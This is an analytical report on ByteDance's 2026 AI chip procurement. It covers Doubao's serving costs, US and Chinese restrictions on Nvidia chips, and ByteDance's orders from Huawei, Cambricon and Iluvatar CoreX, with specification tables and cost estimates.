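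高 and 陈 also write that Seedance earns more than 1 billion yuan in a month, nearly enough to cover the app's computing cost. If so, the app costs around 33 million yuan a day, or 17 fen per user, which narrows the range. Since text chat accounts for only a few fen, features that need more computing probably make up most of the cost.

However, only part of Seedance's revenue is available to pay for the app. LatePost puts its gross margin at 70%, so 1 billion yuan in sales would leave 700 million yuan after the cost of serving the videos. KrASIA notes that accounts of the margin differ.

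The broker Guolian Minsheng Securities calculated in May that a day of free Doubao service would cost 132 million to 240 million yuan even on the cheapest Doubao model, according to *豆包被迫收费养家，反而拉高了「DAA」的能见度* (唐辰同学, 2026). That is four to seven times the figure implied by LatePost's comparison. Both are outside estimates, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the cost is.

唐辰同学 also writes, apparently in error, that Tan disclosed the app's revenue and cost at the June conference, which would make them company figures. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), published during the event, attributes only the token figures to Tan and credits LatePost for the revenue. 钛媒体 was still describing the cost as LatePost's calculation in December.

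On either estimate, the app loses money on every active user, so its losses grow as it gains users. ByteDance introduced a paid version on 24 June. 高 and 陈 also report that ByteDance had begun to move AI resources from consumer products such as Doubao to business services, after senior executives visited the American AI developer Anthropic. If so, Doubao's users are competing with paying business customers for ByteDance's chips, and cheaper chips would make it easier to keep the free service going.

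Chip supply was already limiting usage. According to 高 and 陈, Doubao would consume even more resources if ByteDance could get more of the Nvidia chips it needs for training, and if Chinese inference chips were more plentiful. The published token counts therefore measure how much ByteDance served, and actual demand may have been higher.

Cutting Doubao's cost by one fen per user per day would save 2 million yuan a day, or 730 million yuan a year. That is more than the estimated 600 million yuan price of 50,000 Zhikai chips, although ByteDance would also have to pay for servers, electricity and engineers to adapt the software.

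## Nvidia's chips and the limits on buying them

ByteDance needed permission from two governments to meet this demand with Nvidia chips. Washington decides which accelerators Nvidia may export to China, and Beijing decides which of those may enter the country. Coverage of the June talks often didn't distinguish between the two governments' restrictions. Liu, for example, wrote that Nvidia had left a void "due to regulatory hurdles", which could refer to either government's rules. In the first half of 2026, Washington still kept Nvidia's newest chips out of China, but Beijing was the main obstacle to buying the H200, the best Nvidia chip Washington would license.

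### How US rules rate a chip

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and revised the controls a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

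1,000 × 16 = a TPP of about 16,000

A chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets roughly the same score for both, because the score multiplies speed by bit length.

Under the 2023 rules, an exporter needs a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or certain slower chips with high performance for their area. The licence is harder to get under a "presumption of denial", where the bureau refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, than under "case-by-case" review, where it has no default answer.

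Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 limits, with a TPP of about 2,400. But TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so the H20 scored low and was still good at inference.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) closed that gap by also limiting bandwidth. Since January 2026, a chip must be below both of the rule's limits to qualify for case-by-case review.

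| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | about 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 4,800 GB/s |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

The limits are generous for inference. A chip with just under 6,500 GB/s could generate up to 93 tokens a second for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, almost twice the H100's 48. But the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the US when it came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for China just below the limits.

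### Washington's reversals

The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume them three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia told investors that the April licence requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips. In August 2025, the company agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences.

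According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee. The January rule put this into effect. Tom's Hardware reports that each H200 goes from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to the US for inspection, where the government collects the 25% as a duty, and then to China. The chips pass through the US because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

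The rule also requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and that shipments of each product to China will not exceed half of those for use in the US. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

Other conditions apply to the buyer and are awkward for a company with a cloud business. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, including for training and inference. The application must also list remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company. ByteDance would have to either disclose many of Volcano Engine's customers or keep their work off the H200s.

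Even so, Washington was willing to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved, out of 3.4 million requested.

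That is an approval rate of about 26%, but some applications for the other 2.5 million chips may have been pending rather than refused. The cap on shipments would also have made it hard to approve everything, because to send all 3.4 million chips to China under the January rule, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship 6.8 million of the same products to American users.

### Beijing's restrictions

Beijing began to discourage Nvidia purchases soon after Washington reopened H20 sales. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. The Information reported in November that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia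 chips in new data centres.

The H200 got a similar reception. After Trump's December announcement, Chinese officials called in technology companies and considered setting conditions on purchases, according to Tom's Hardware. By mid-January David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted his comment on the day Washington announced the new rule. That week, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let H200s in.

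Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the US was close to completing the licences but that Nvidia was still waiting for Beijing's consent. Dataconomy, which reported the remark, also cited a Financial Times report that Chinese customers were holding back orders until the licences and their conditions were settled. So buyers also had some objections of their own to the American terms.

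On 14 July, a month after Reuters reported the Iluvatar talks, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported from the same hearing that these exports included chips sent to Hong Kong.

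Beijing was then about to relax its limits slightly. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry while still aiming for self-sufficiency. On that reading, the H200s were for training, and inference was the market Beijing most wanted to leave to Chinese chipmakers.

In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. According to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), the US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers. Purchases also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, according to now Finance's summary of the same report,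 *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

Beijing's preference for keeping the chips abroad conflicted with the January US rule, which offers case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau and keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. The US counts Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so Hong Kong and Macau were the only places outside the mainland where a Chinese company had a realistic chance of a licence.

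Chinese regulators told companies that they could use H200s in Hong Kong. But the city had too few data centres to house many of them, and its power supply was a concern, according to now Finance. Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly reserved for Chinese customers.

### What ByteDance bought

ByteDance had hoped to buy far more than 10,000 H200s. The South China Morning Post reported in December 2025 that the company planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from about 85 billion yuan in 2025, if China allowed H200 sales. At an assumed $25,000 each, 10,000 H200s would cost $250 million, or 1.7 billion yuan, which is less than 2% of the planned spending. The full 100,000 would have cost 17% of it.

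More chips may have followed in the autumn. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and H20, in its third quarter, roughly August to October. Bloomberg attributed the figure to Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If these were all H200s at $25,000 each, the sales would come to 96,000 chips for all Chinese customers, about 11% of the number Washington had approved. Nvidia did not say how many went to ByteDance.

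Those sales had stopped by 17 November, when Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as a choice to avoid further trouble with Washington, but also notes that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Either could explain the halt. The January rule still allows licences for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, so ByteDance could in principle turn to AMD, though it would presumably need Beijing's approval for that too.

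### Huang's "zero"

Reuters reported in June, in a story carried by The Standard, that Huang had said Nvidia's market share in China had "effectively fallen to zero". The story does not date the remark or define the market. Huang made much the same claim in October 2025, when he said at an investor event that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero.

The figure makes sense only as a description of Nvidia's current sales of advanced AI chips in China. It leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought earlier and still run, and those they use in other countries. It also can't describe 2025 as a whole, because Chinese chipmakers had only about 41% of that year's market for AI accelerator servers and foreign suppliers had the rest. The figure was out of date by the autumn of 2026, given the $2.4 billion quarter, but Nvidia's halt may have made it accurate again.

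### Nvidia chips outside China

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips abroad, by owning data centres there or renting capacity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. US rules treated owning and renting very differently until November 2026.

Advanced chips for a Chinese company's own foreign sites have required a US licence since November 2023. The Biden administration later folded this requirement into a worldwide one, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced it would not enforce. Some exporters then asked in 2025 whether the old requirement still applied.

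The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had until further notice. But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the guidance did not define the term, which left some doubt over whether existing sites could rely on it.

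Renting was easier because the controls mostly covered shipments of chips, not remote use. A data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. Technopolis News claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. It cites the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens as saying that this may have happened at data centres outside China. The article gives no evidence for individual models, so its claim is weak evidence of how Doubao was trained.

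The US moved to close this route in mid-November 2026 with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

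It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers based in the US. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and companies with pending sales have 90 days to get licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That gives these companies until about mid-February 2027.

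This rule could matter more to ByteDance than the end of H200 sales. Technopolis News cites a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would have come to less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may include lost sales to customers with no connection to China, but it suggests that Chinese companies were getting far more Nvidia computing abroad than at home.

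### Did US controls drive the June talks?

The timing of US controls does not fit well with the common explanation that deals like the one with Iluvatar result from tighter restrictions. In the six months before Reuters's report, Washington had loosened its policy on the H200. The guidance of 31 May restated a 2023 requirement, and only two weeks after it, sources already expected Iluvatar to deliver 50,000 chips that year. The remote-access rule came five months later.

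ByteDance could not buy Blackwell chips for its data centres in China because the United States would not allow the sale. If both governments had allowed it, ByteDance would have had less need for Chinese chips. But Beijing was turning away the less powerful H200, and there is little reason to think it would have accepted a stronger competitor to Huawei.

The evidence better supports Chinese refusal as the more immediate cause. By August, ByteDance had American clearance for up to 100,000 H200s and Nvidia had half a million in stock, yet only about 10,000 had reached ByteDance. Beijing's restrictions account for most of that gap. It is less clear how much the missing chips would have reduced ByteDance's interest in Iluvatar. LatePost reported that ByteDance wanted more Nvidia chips for training, so it might have bought Chinese inference chips anyway. More H200s could still have helped with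 inference indirectly, by freeing older Nvidia chips for Doubao.

Fear of being cut off again is a plausible motive, but it is harder to document because neither Reuters nor the South China Morning Post cited a source who gave it as ByteDance's reason. The company had grounds for this fear. Between April and September 2025, Washington stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again, and Beijing told ByteDance to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. A company planning data centres years ahead could not rely on either government's policy lasting that long. Chinese chips also carry political risk, because their makers depend on foreign manufacturing equipment and memory that the US also restricts, but Washington cannot stop ByteDance from buying a chip that a Chinese company has already made.

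US controls did contribute, but more slowly. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before October 2022, and the controls gave it a stronger reason by making dependence on Nvidia look much riskier. Beijing then used its power over imports to steer large buyers such as ByteDance towards Chinese suppliers, even when Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

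## ByteDance's 2026 chip budget and its orders from Huawei and Cambricon

By the June talks, ByteDance was already planning much larger purchases of other Chinese chips. It reportedly meant to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2026 and had pre-ordered about 200,000 chips from Cambricon. The Iluvatar order would have cost an estimated 600 million yuan, about 0.4% of the smallest AI budget reported for the year. ByteDance does not publish its AI budget, so the figures come from unnamed people.

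### How the budget grew

On 23 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from about 150 billion in 2025. More than half was meant for advanced chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* puts the planned spending on AI processors at 85 billion yuan, or 53% of the total.

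The plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan by 9 May, according to two people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of them attributed the increase partly to higher memory prices, so some of the extra money would not buy more computing. ByteDance had also set aside a larger share for Chinese chips, though Feng gives no percentage.

Eighteen days later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering capital expenditure of as much as $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan at June's exchange rate.

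| Reported | Account | Planned for 2026 | Status | Iluvatar order's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 December 2025 | Financial Times, retold by SiliconANGLE | 160 billion yuan | Early plan | 0.4% |
| 9 May 2026 | Feng | Over 200 billion yuan | Revised plan | Under 0.3% |
| 27 May 2026 | Bloomberg | Up to $70 billion | Under discussion | 0.13% at the maximum |

Different definitions probably explain little of the jump in May. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* puts ByteDance's 2025 spending at around $25 billion, a little above the Financial Times's figure of 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion). More likely, Feng's sources described an approved minimum, while Bloomberg's described the most ByteDance might spend.

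ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion in September, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. By then it had nearly secured a $29.6 billion loan for general corporate purposes. Its net profit for the first half of the year had fallen to $20 billion as AI spending rose, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Two such halves plus the loan would come to about $70 billion, barely enough to cover the maximum.

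The newest figure, reported on 12 November by 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026), is again up to $70 billion. The article called the investment plan central to ByteDance's AI strategy but did not tie the sum to a particular year. The safest reading is that ByteDance budgeted at least 200 billion yuan for 2026 and may have spent much more.

### How much of it was for chips

The Financial Times gave the only reported total for ByteDance's AI processor budget, 85 billion yuan, which is hard to reconcile with the company's reported purchase plans. The South China Morning Post put the figure for Nvidia chips alone at 100 billion yuan. Adding 40 billion for Huawei brings the total to 140 billion, about two-thirds more than the budget.

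The Nvidia figure, however, depended on China allowing H200 sales. According to EqualOcean, ByteDance would also spend significantly more if it could buy the H200 without restrictions. The 85 billion yuan therefore looks more like a plan for a year with few H200s. In that case, Huawei would have received almost half of the processor budget and Iluvatar about 0.7%.

The same account mentions a trial order of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each, or about $400 million in total. That is more than four times the estimated value of the Iluvatar order.

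### Huawei's Ascend chips

In 2024, ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei but had received only 30% of them when Reuters reported on the order, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*. The roughly 70,000 undelivered chips exceeded the whole order it later discussed with Iluvatar.

TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese chip news site Icsmart, reported that ByteDance almost stopped buying Ascend chips in 2025 but planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026. Icsmart attributed the change to the halt in H20 supplies in April 2025 and the rapid growth in Doubao's token use. It also reported a first order worth tens of billions of yuan, with deliveries to begin soon.

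That first order may have been less firm than it sounded. Three months later, Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) reported that ByteDance was still only planning to order Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950PR, after successful tests. Huawei had struggled to sell the previous flagship, the 910C, to large private technology companies.

The 950PR is one of two versions of the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI calls Huawei's flagship for 2026. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. When Huawei announced the chips in September 2025, it said both would perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. The 950PR was to have 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT 144 GB with 4 TB/s.

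These figures make the 950PR almost the reverse of Nvidia's H20. It is more than three times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic but reads memory less than half as fast. For the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, its decode limit is:

1.6 TB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 23 tokens per second for one user

The H20's limit is 59. But for a 1,000-token prompt, the 950PR needs at least 0.14 seconds of arithmetic, while the H20 needs nearly half a second in the same 8-bit format. The website Dear Hueman repeats a claim that the 950PR has 2.87 times the H20's performance. That can be true of arithmetic, and therefore of prefill, but not of generating tokens for a single user.

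Dear Hueman also gives a price of $6,900 to $9,700 per card, depending on the memory. If that is right, $5.6 billion would buy roughly 580,000 to 810,000 cards, or fewer if the money also covered servers and networking, as it probably did.

Huawei's forecast casts some doubt on the figure of 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion). The company expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware. If ByteDance's purchases rose from almost nothing to $5.6 billion, Huawei's sales to everyone else would have to fall from $7.5 billion to $6.4 billion, even though Alibaba and Tencent were ordering too. ByteDance may have cut its plan or spread it over more than a year, or the 40 billion yuan may include equipment that Huawei does not count as chip revenue.

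### Cambricon's Siyuan chips

Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, designs AI chips and pays other companies to make them. ByteDance reportedly buys its Siyuan 590. The market research firm TrendForce describes the 590 as an upgrade of the 2021 Siyuan 290, which had 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Cambricon does not appear to have published the 590's memory size or bandwidth, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for this chip and can't easily judge what it is best at.

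Cambricon's revenue rose 453% in 2025 to 6.5 billion yuan, according to Lee's *700 million yuan paper profit underpins turnaround*. In the first half of 2026, its cloud products, which include its data-centre chips, brought in 5.994 billion yuan, or 99.98% of revenue, according to TrendForce. That was about twice the company's total revenue for the first half of 2025, which Yeo and Li (2025) put at 2.9 billion yuan in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*.

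Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon's five largest customers provided 94% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and the largest about 80%. Cambricon's annual report for 2024 has nearly the same percentages, so Tom's Hardware may have attached them to the wrong period. 80% of revenue would be 2.3 billion yuan for the first half of 2025 but only 0.9 billion for all of 2024.

Cambricon does not name this customer. Chinese media identify it as ByteDance, and Caixin, a Chinese business publication, reported that ByteDance had pre-ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s. Tom's Hardware states as fact that ByteDance is Cambricon's largest customer, while TrendForce qualifies the claim with "reportedly", and *Inside Cambricon’s AI workload Test* (Liao, 2026) still referred to "large-customer rumors" in July.

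The evidence that ByteDance buys from Cambricon is stronger than the evidence that it is the 80% customer, which is still an inference from press reports. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says Cambricon's chip is especially popular with ByteDance, and two people told Reuters in December that Cambricon was one of ByteDance's long-standing suppliers.

Cambricon's average revenue per chip gives a rough value for the pre-order. Tom's Hardware has reported estimates of Cambricon's 2025 output ranging from 116,000 chips to the 142,000 that Goldman Sachs expected. Dividing revenue of 6.5 billion yuan by these figures gives about 46,000 to 56,000 yuan per chip, so 200,000 chips would cost 9 to 11 billion yuan, or 15 to 19 times the estimated value of the Iluvatar order. The pre-order is probably worth more than this, because the average includes Cambricon's cheaper chips.

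The pre-order was also larger than Cambricon's entire output in 2025. According to Bloomberg, Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. But TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* reported that only about 20% of the 590 and 690 chips produced worked, and warned of memory shortages. TrendForce cites reports of supply disruptions in late 2025 and rumours that the 690 had been delayed from the end of 2025 to the second half of 2026, when it would be available only in limited numbers.

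Cambricon appears to have been behind its target by the middle of the year, judging by its accounts. At the 2025 average price, its revenue for the first half of 2026 equates to about 107,000 to 131,000 chips, roughly half the 250,000 that a steady pace towards 500,000 would require. It could have shipped more if prices had fallen, but they would have needed to fall by about half to close the gap.

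### Does each supplier have its own job?

Lv and Chen wrote in Yicai in June that Ascend chips are for training, Cambricon chips for demanding inference and Zhikai chips for heavy online traffic. But they were describing each series' general purpose, and cited no one on how ByteDance uses the chips.

| Supplier | Main chip | Reported quantity or value | Approximate price per chip | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
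| Huawei | Ascend 950PR | Over 40 billion yuan | 47,000–66,000 yuan | Planned for 2026 |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | About 200,000 chips, or 9–11 billion yuan | 46,000–56,000 yuan | Pre-ordered |
| Iluvatar | Zhikai | At least 50,000 chips, or 0.6 billion yuan | 12,000 yuan | In talks in June |

Most of ByteDance's planned spending on Huawei chips in 2026 was probably for inference rather than training. The Ascend chip that it tested and planned to order that year is an inference chip with slow memory. The 950DT, the version meant for training, came much later. The first cluster built with it began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). ByteDance could have trained on older Ascend chips, and Wccftech mentions a 2024 plan to train a new model on the 910B. But ByteDance was also training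 its latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and wanted more of those chips.

Cambricon's stated role is plausible but too vague to check. Tom's Hardware describes its Siyuan chips as suitable for both training and inference, and no public account specifies which ByteDance services use them.

Iluvatar's role makes sense on price, since a Zhikai chip costs 12,000 yuan, roughly a fifth to a quarter as much as a Siyuan 590 or an Ascend 950PR. On purchase price alone, it would need only a fifth to a quarter of their output to match their cost per token. In practice it needs more, because four slow chips take up more server slots than one fast chip and usually need more power. Such a chip has the best chance of competing on simple, high-volume requests to a small model.

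Based on the specifications, ByteDance could instead divide the work by phase, using the 950PR for prefill and passing the cache to chips with faster memory for decode. Its engineers had already divided decode between two Nvidia chips in a similar way. Nobody has reported that ByteDance splits prefill and decode like this with the 950PR.

ByteDance also looked beyond Chinese suppliers for inference chips. In October it joined Alibaba and Tencent in ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia warned that it might fill only 5% to 10% of such orders. The companies seem to have been unable to get enough inference chips from any source.

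### What a third supplier could add

That shortage is the best reason for ByteDance to place such a small order with Iluvatar. Huawei had once delivered less than a third of what ByteDance ordered, and Cambricon was struggling to raise output. Both also relied on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, according to SemiAnalysis and Tom's Hardware, so a problem there could delay both suppliers at once. Iluvatar would be a useful backup only if it could get its chips made when the other two could not.

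The order would also test whether Iluvatar can deliver on time, keep quality steady and fix faults across a large fleet, which ByteDance can't learn from the few servers it needs to measure a chip's speed. At eight chips per server, 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers. According to gentic.news, a less established source that retells the South China Morning Post's report, Iluvatar won the order because of its price and its ability to deliver tens of thousands of chips, which other second-tier makers had found difficult.

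A third supplier could also help ByteDance bargain, though Huawei had little reason to lower its prices in 2026. Buyers wanted more chips than Chinese factories could make, and Iluvatar was too small to replace much of Huawei's supply. If Huawei did cut its prices by 1.5%, ByteDance would save 600 million yuan on a 40-billion-yuan purchase, as much as the Iluvatar order would cost. ByteDance had more leverage over Iluvatar because it was also talking to other second-tier chipmakers, which may help to explain the "favourable" price that Liu reported.

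By December, ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips in response to the new US limits on renting computing abroad. Two people told Reuters that the company would spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The article does not mention Iluvatar, perhaps because it left out smaller suppliers, but it gives no sign that the June talks had made Iluvatar a major one.

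## Iluvatar CoreX, its chips and its accounts

Iluvatar is a listed company, so unlike ByteDance it must publish accounts. In the first half of 2026, its revenue from Zhikai inference chips was 654.2 million yuan, 7.5 times what it was a year earlier. At Huatai's estimated price, that revenue represents about 54,500 chips, so Iluvatar could supply an order for 50,000. Iluvatar does not name any customers in the accounts. Its chip business was still losing money and using up cash.

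### From its founding to the Hong Kong listing

Iluvatar registered in Shanghai in December 2015. It released its first Zhikai chip in 2022, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX's Stock Jumps in Hong Kong Trading Debut* calls the company the first Chinese chip designer to mass-produce GPGPUs for both training and inference.

The founder, Li Yunpeng, left in 2021, and a former chief executive, Diao Shijing, formally left in May 2025. These details come from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025). The digest calls for some caution because it misdates the share offering by a year, although its revenue figures match the company's accounts. Gai Lujiang is now both chairman and chief executive.

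Revenue roughly doubled in each of the last two full years, but losses grew too.

| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Net profit or loss, million yuan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 189 | –554 |
| 2023 | 289 | –817 |
| 2024 | 540 | –892 |
| 2025 | 1,034 | –1,004 |
| First half of 2026 | 946 | +106 |

Much of the early revenue came from the government, as Reuters's source and Dina both indicated. In the business review of its annual report, Iluvatar CoreX sorts customers by industry and lists finance, healthcare and transport among the main ones. Many Chinese banks, hospitals and transport operators are state-owned, so the list is consistent with heavy public procurement but doesn't show how much there was. According to Caixin's digest, Chinese chipmakers depended on contracts from government and telecom carriers because their chips lagged behind Nvidia's in training large models and in software.

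Most of these customers bought little. By June 2025, according to the brokerage uSMART, Iluvatar had delivered more than 52,000 units in total to over 290 customers, an average of about 180 each. ByteDance's reported order would have nearly equalled all those deliveries. Iluvatar had only 0.3% of China's GPGPU market in 2024, according to TecStudio's *Iluvatar CoreX diz que GPU Tiangai 300 supera NVIDIA H200* (2026).

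Iluvatar opened its share offering on 30 December 2025, selling 25.4 million shares at HK$144.60 each. It raised HK$3.5 billion after costs, and Hong Kong's retail investors applied for more than 400 times the shares set aside for them, according to Bamboo Works' *Iluvatar rises in Hong Kong trading debut*. Investors who had committed in advance took 43% of the offering. They included the telecom equipment maker ZTE and the chip packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics, according to the financial news site Finet.

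Iluvatar CoreX began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The shares opened 31.5% above the offer price and were still up 12.4% at midday, which valued the company at HK$41.3 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Climbs in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

### The Zhikai and Tiangai chips

Iluvatar CoreX discloses little about its chips' hardware. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 28 August, describes Zhikai chips as having "enhanced integer computing units and optimized data channels". It gives no memory size or bandwidth, so outsiders can't calculate how fast a Zhikai chip could generate tokens.

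The mention of integer units suggests that Zhikai chips run models whose weights are stored as whole numbers, probably eight bits long. Iluvatar says the next generation will expand support for low-precision formats. These store each weight in fewer bits, so the chip reads less data for each token.

More figures are available for the Tiangai series, though most are unofficial. Barchart's *Iluvatar CoreX's Hong Kong IPO*, a company press release, says Iluvatar was the first Chinese company to mass-produce a training GPGPU on a 7-nanometre process. The hardware database EvoKernel lists memory and bandwidth for the Tiangai 100 in *天数智芯 天垓 100* and for the H200 in *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*. 凤凰网's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026) describes the newest chip, the Tiangai 300.

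| | Tiangai 100 | Tiangai 150 | Tiangai 300 | Nvidia H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 7 nm | – | – | 4 nm |
| Memory | 32 GB | – | 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | – | – | 4.8 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 95 or 147 | 190 | – | 989 |
| 8-bit floating-point numbers | No | – | Yes | Yes |

EvoKernel lists the Tiangai 100's speed as 95 trillion operations per second, while TrendForce cites a total processing performance of 2,352, which works out to 147 trillion at 16 bits. At the higher figure, the chip would be about as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H20, but it has less than a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

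Low bandwidth would hurt the Tiangai 100 most when it generates tokens. For a model with 13 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the limits for one user are:

Tiangai 100: 1.2 TB/s ÷ 13 GB ≈ 92 tokens per second

H200: 4.8 TB/s ÷ 13 GB ≈ 369 tokens per second

Even an old Tiangai chip could run a small chatbot well, since 92 tokens a second is faster than anyone reads. A 70-billion-parameter model would need at least three of these chips just to hold its weights.

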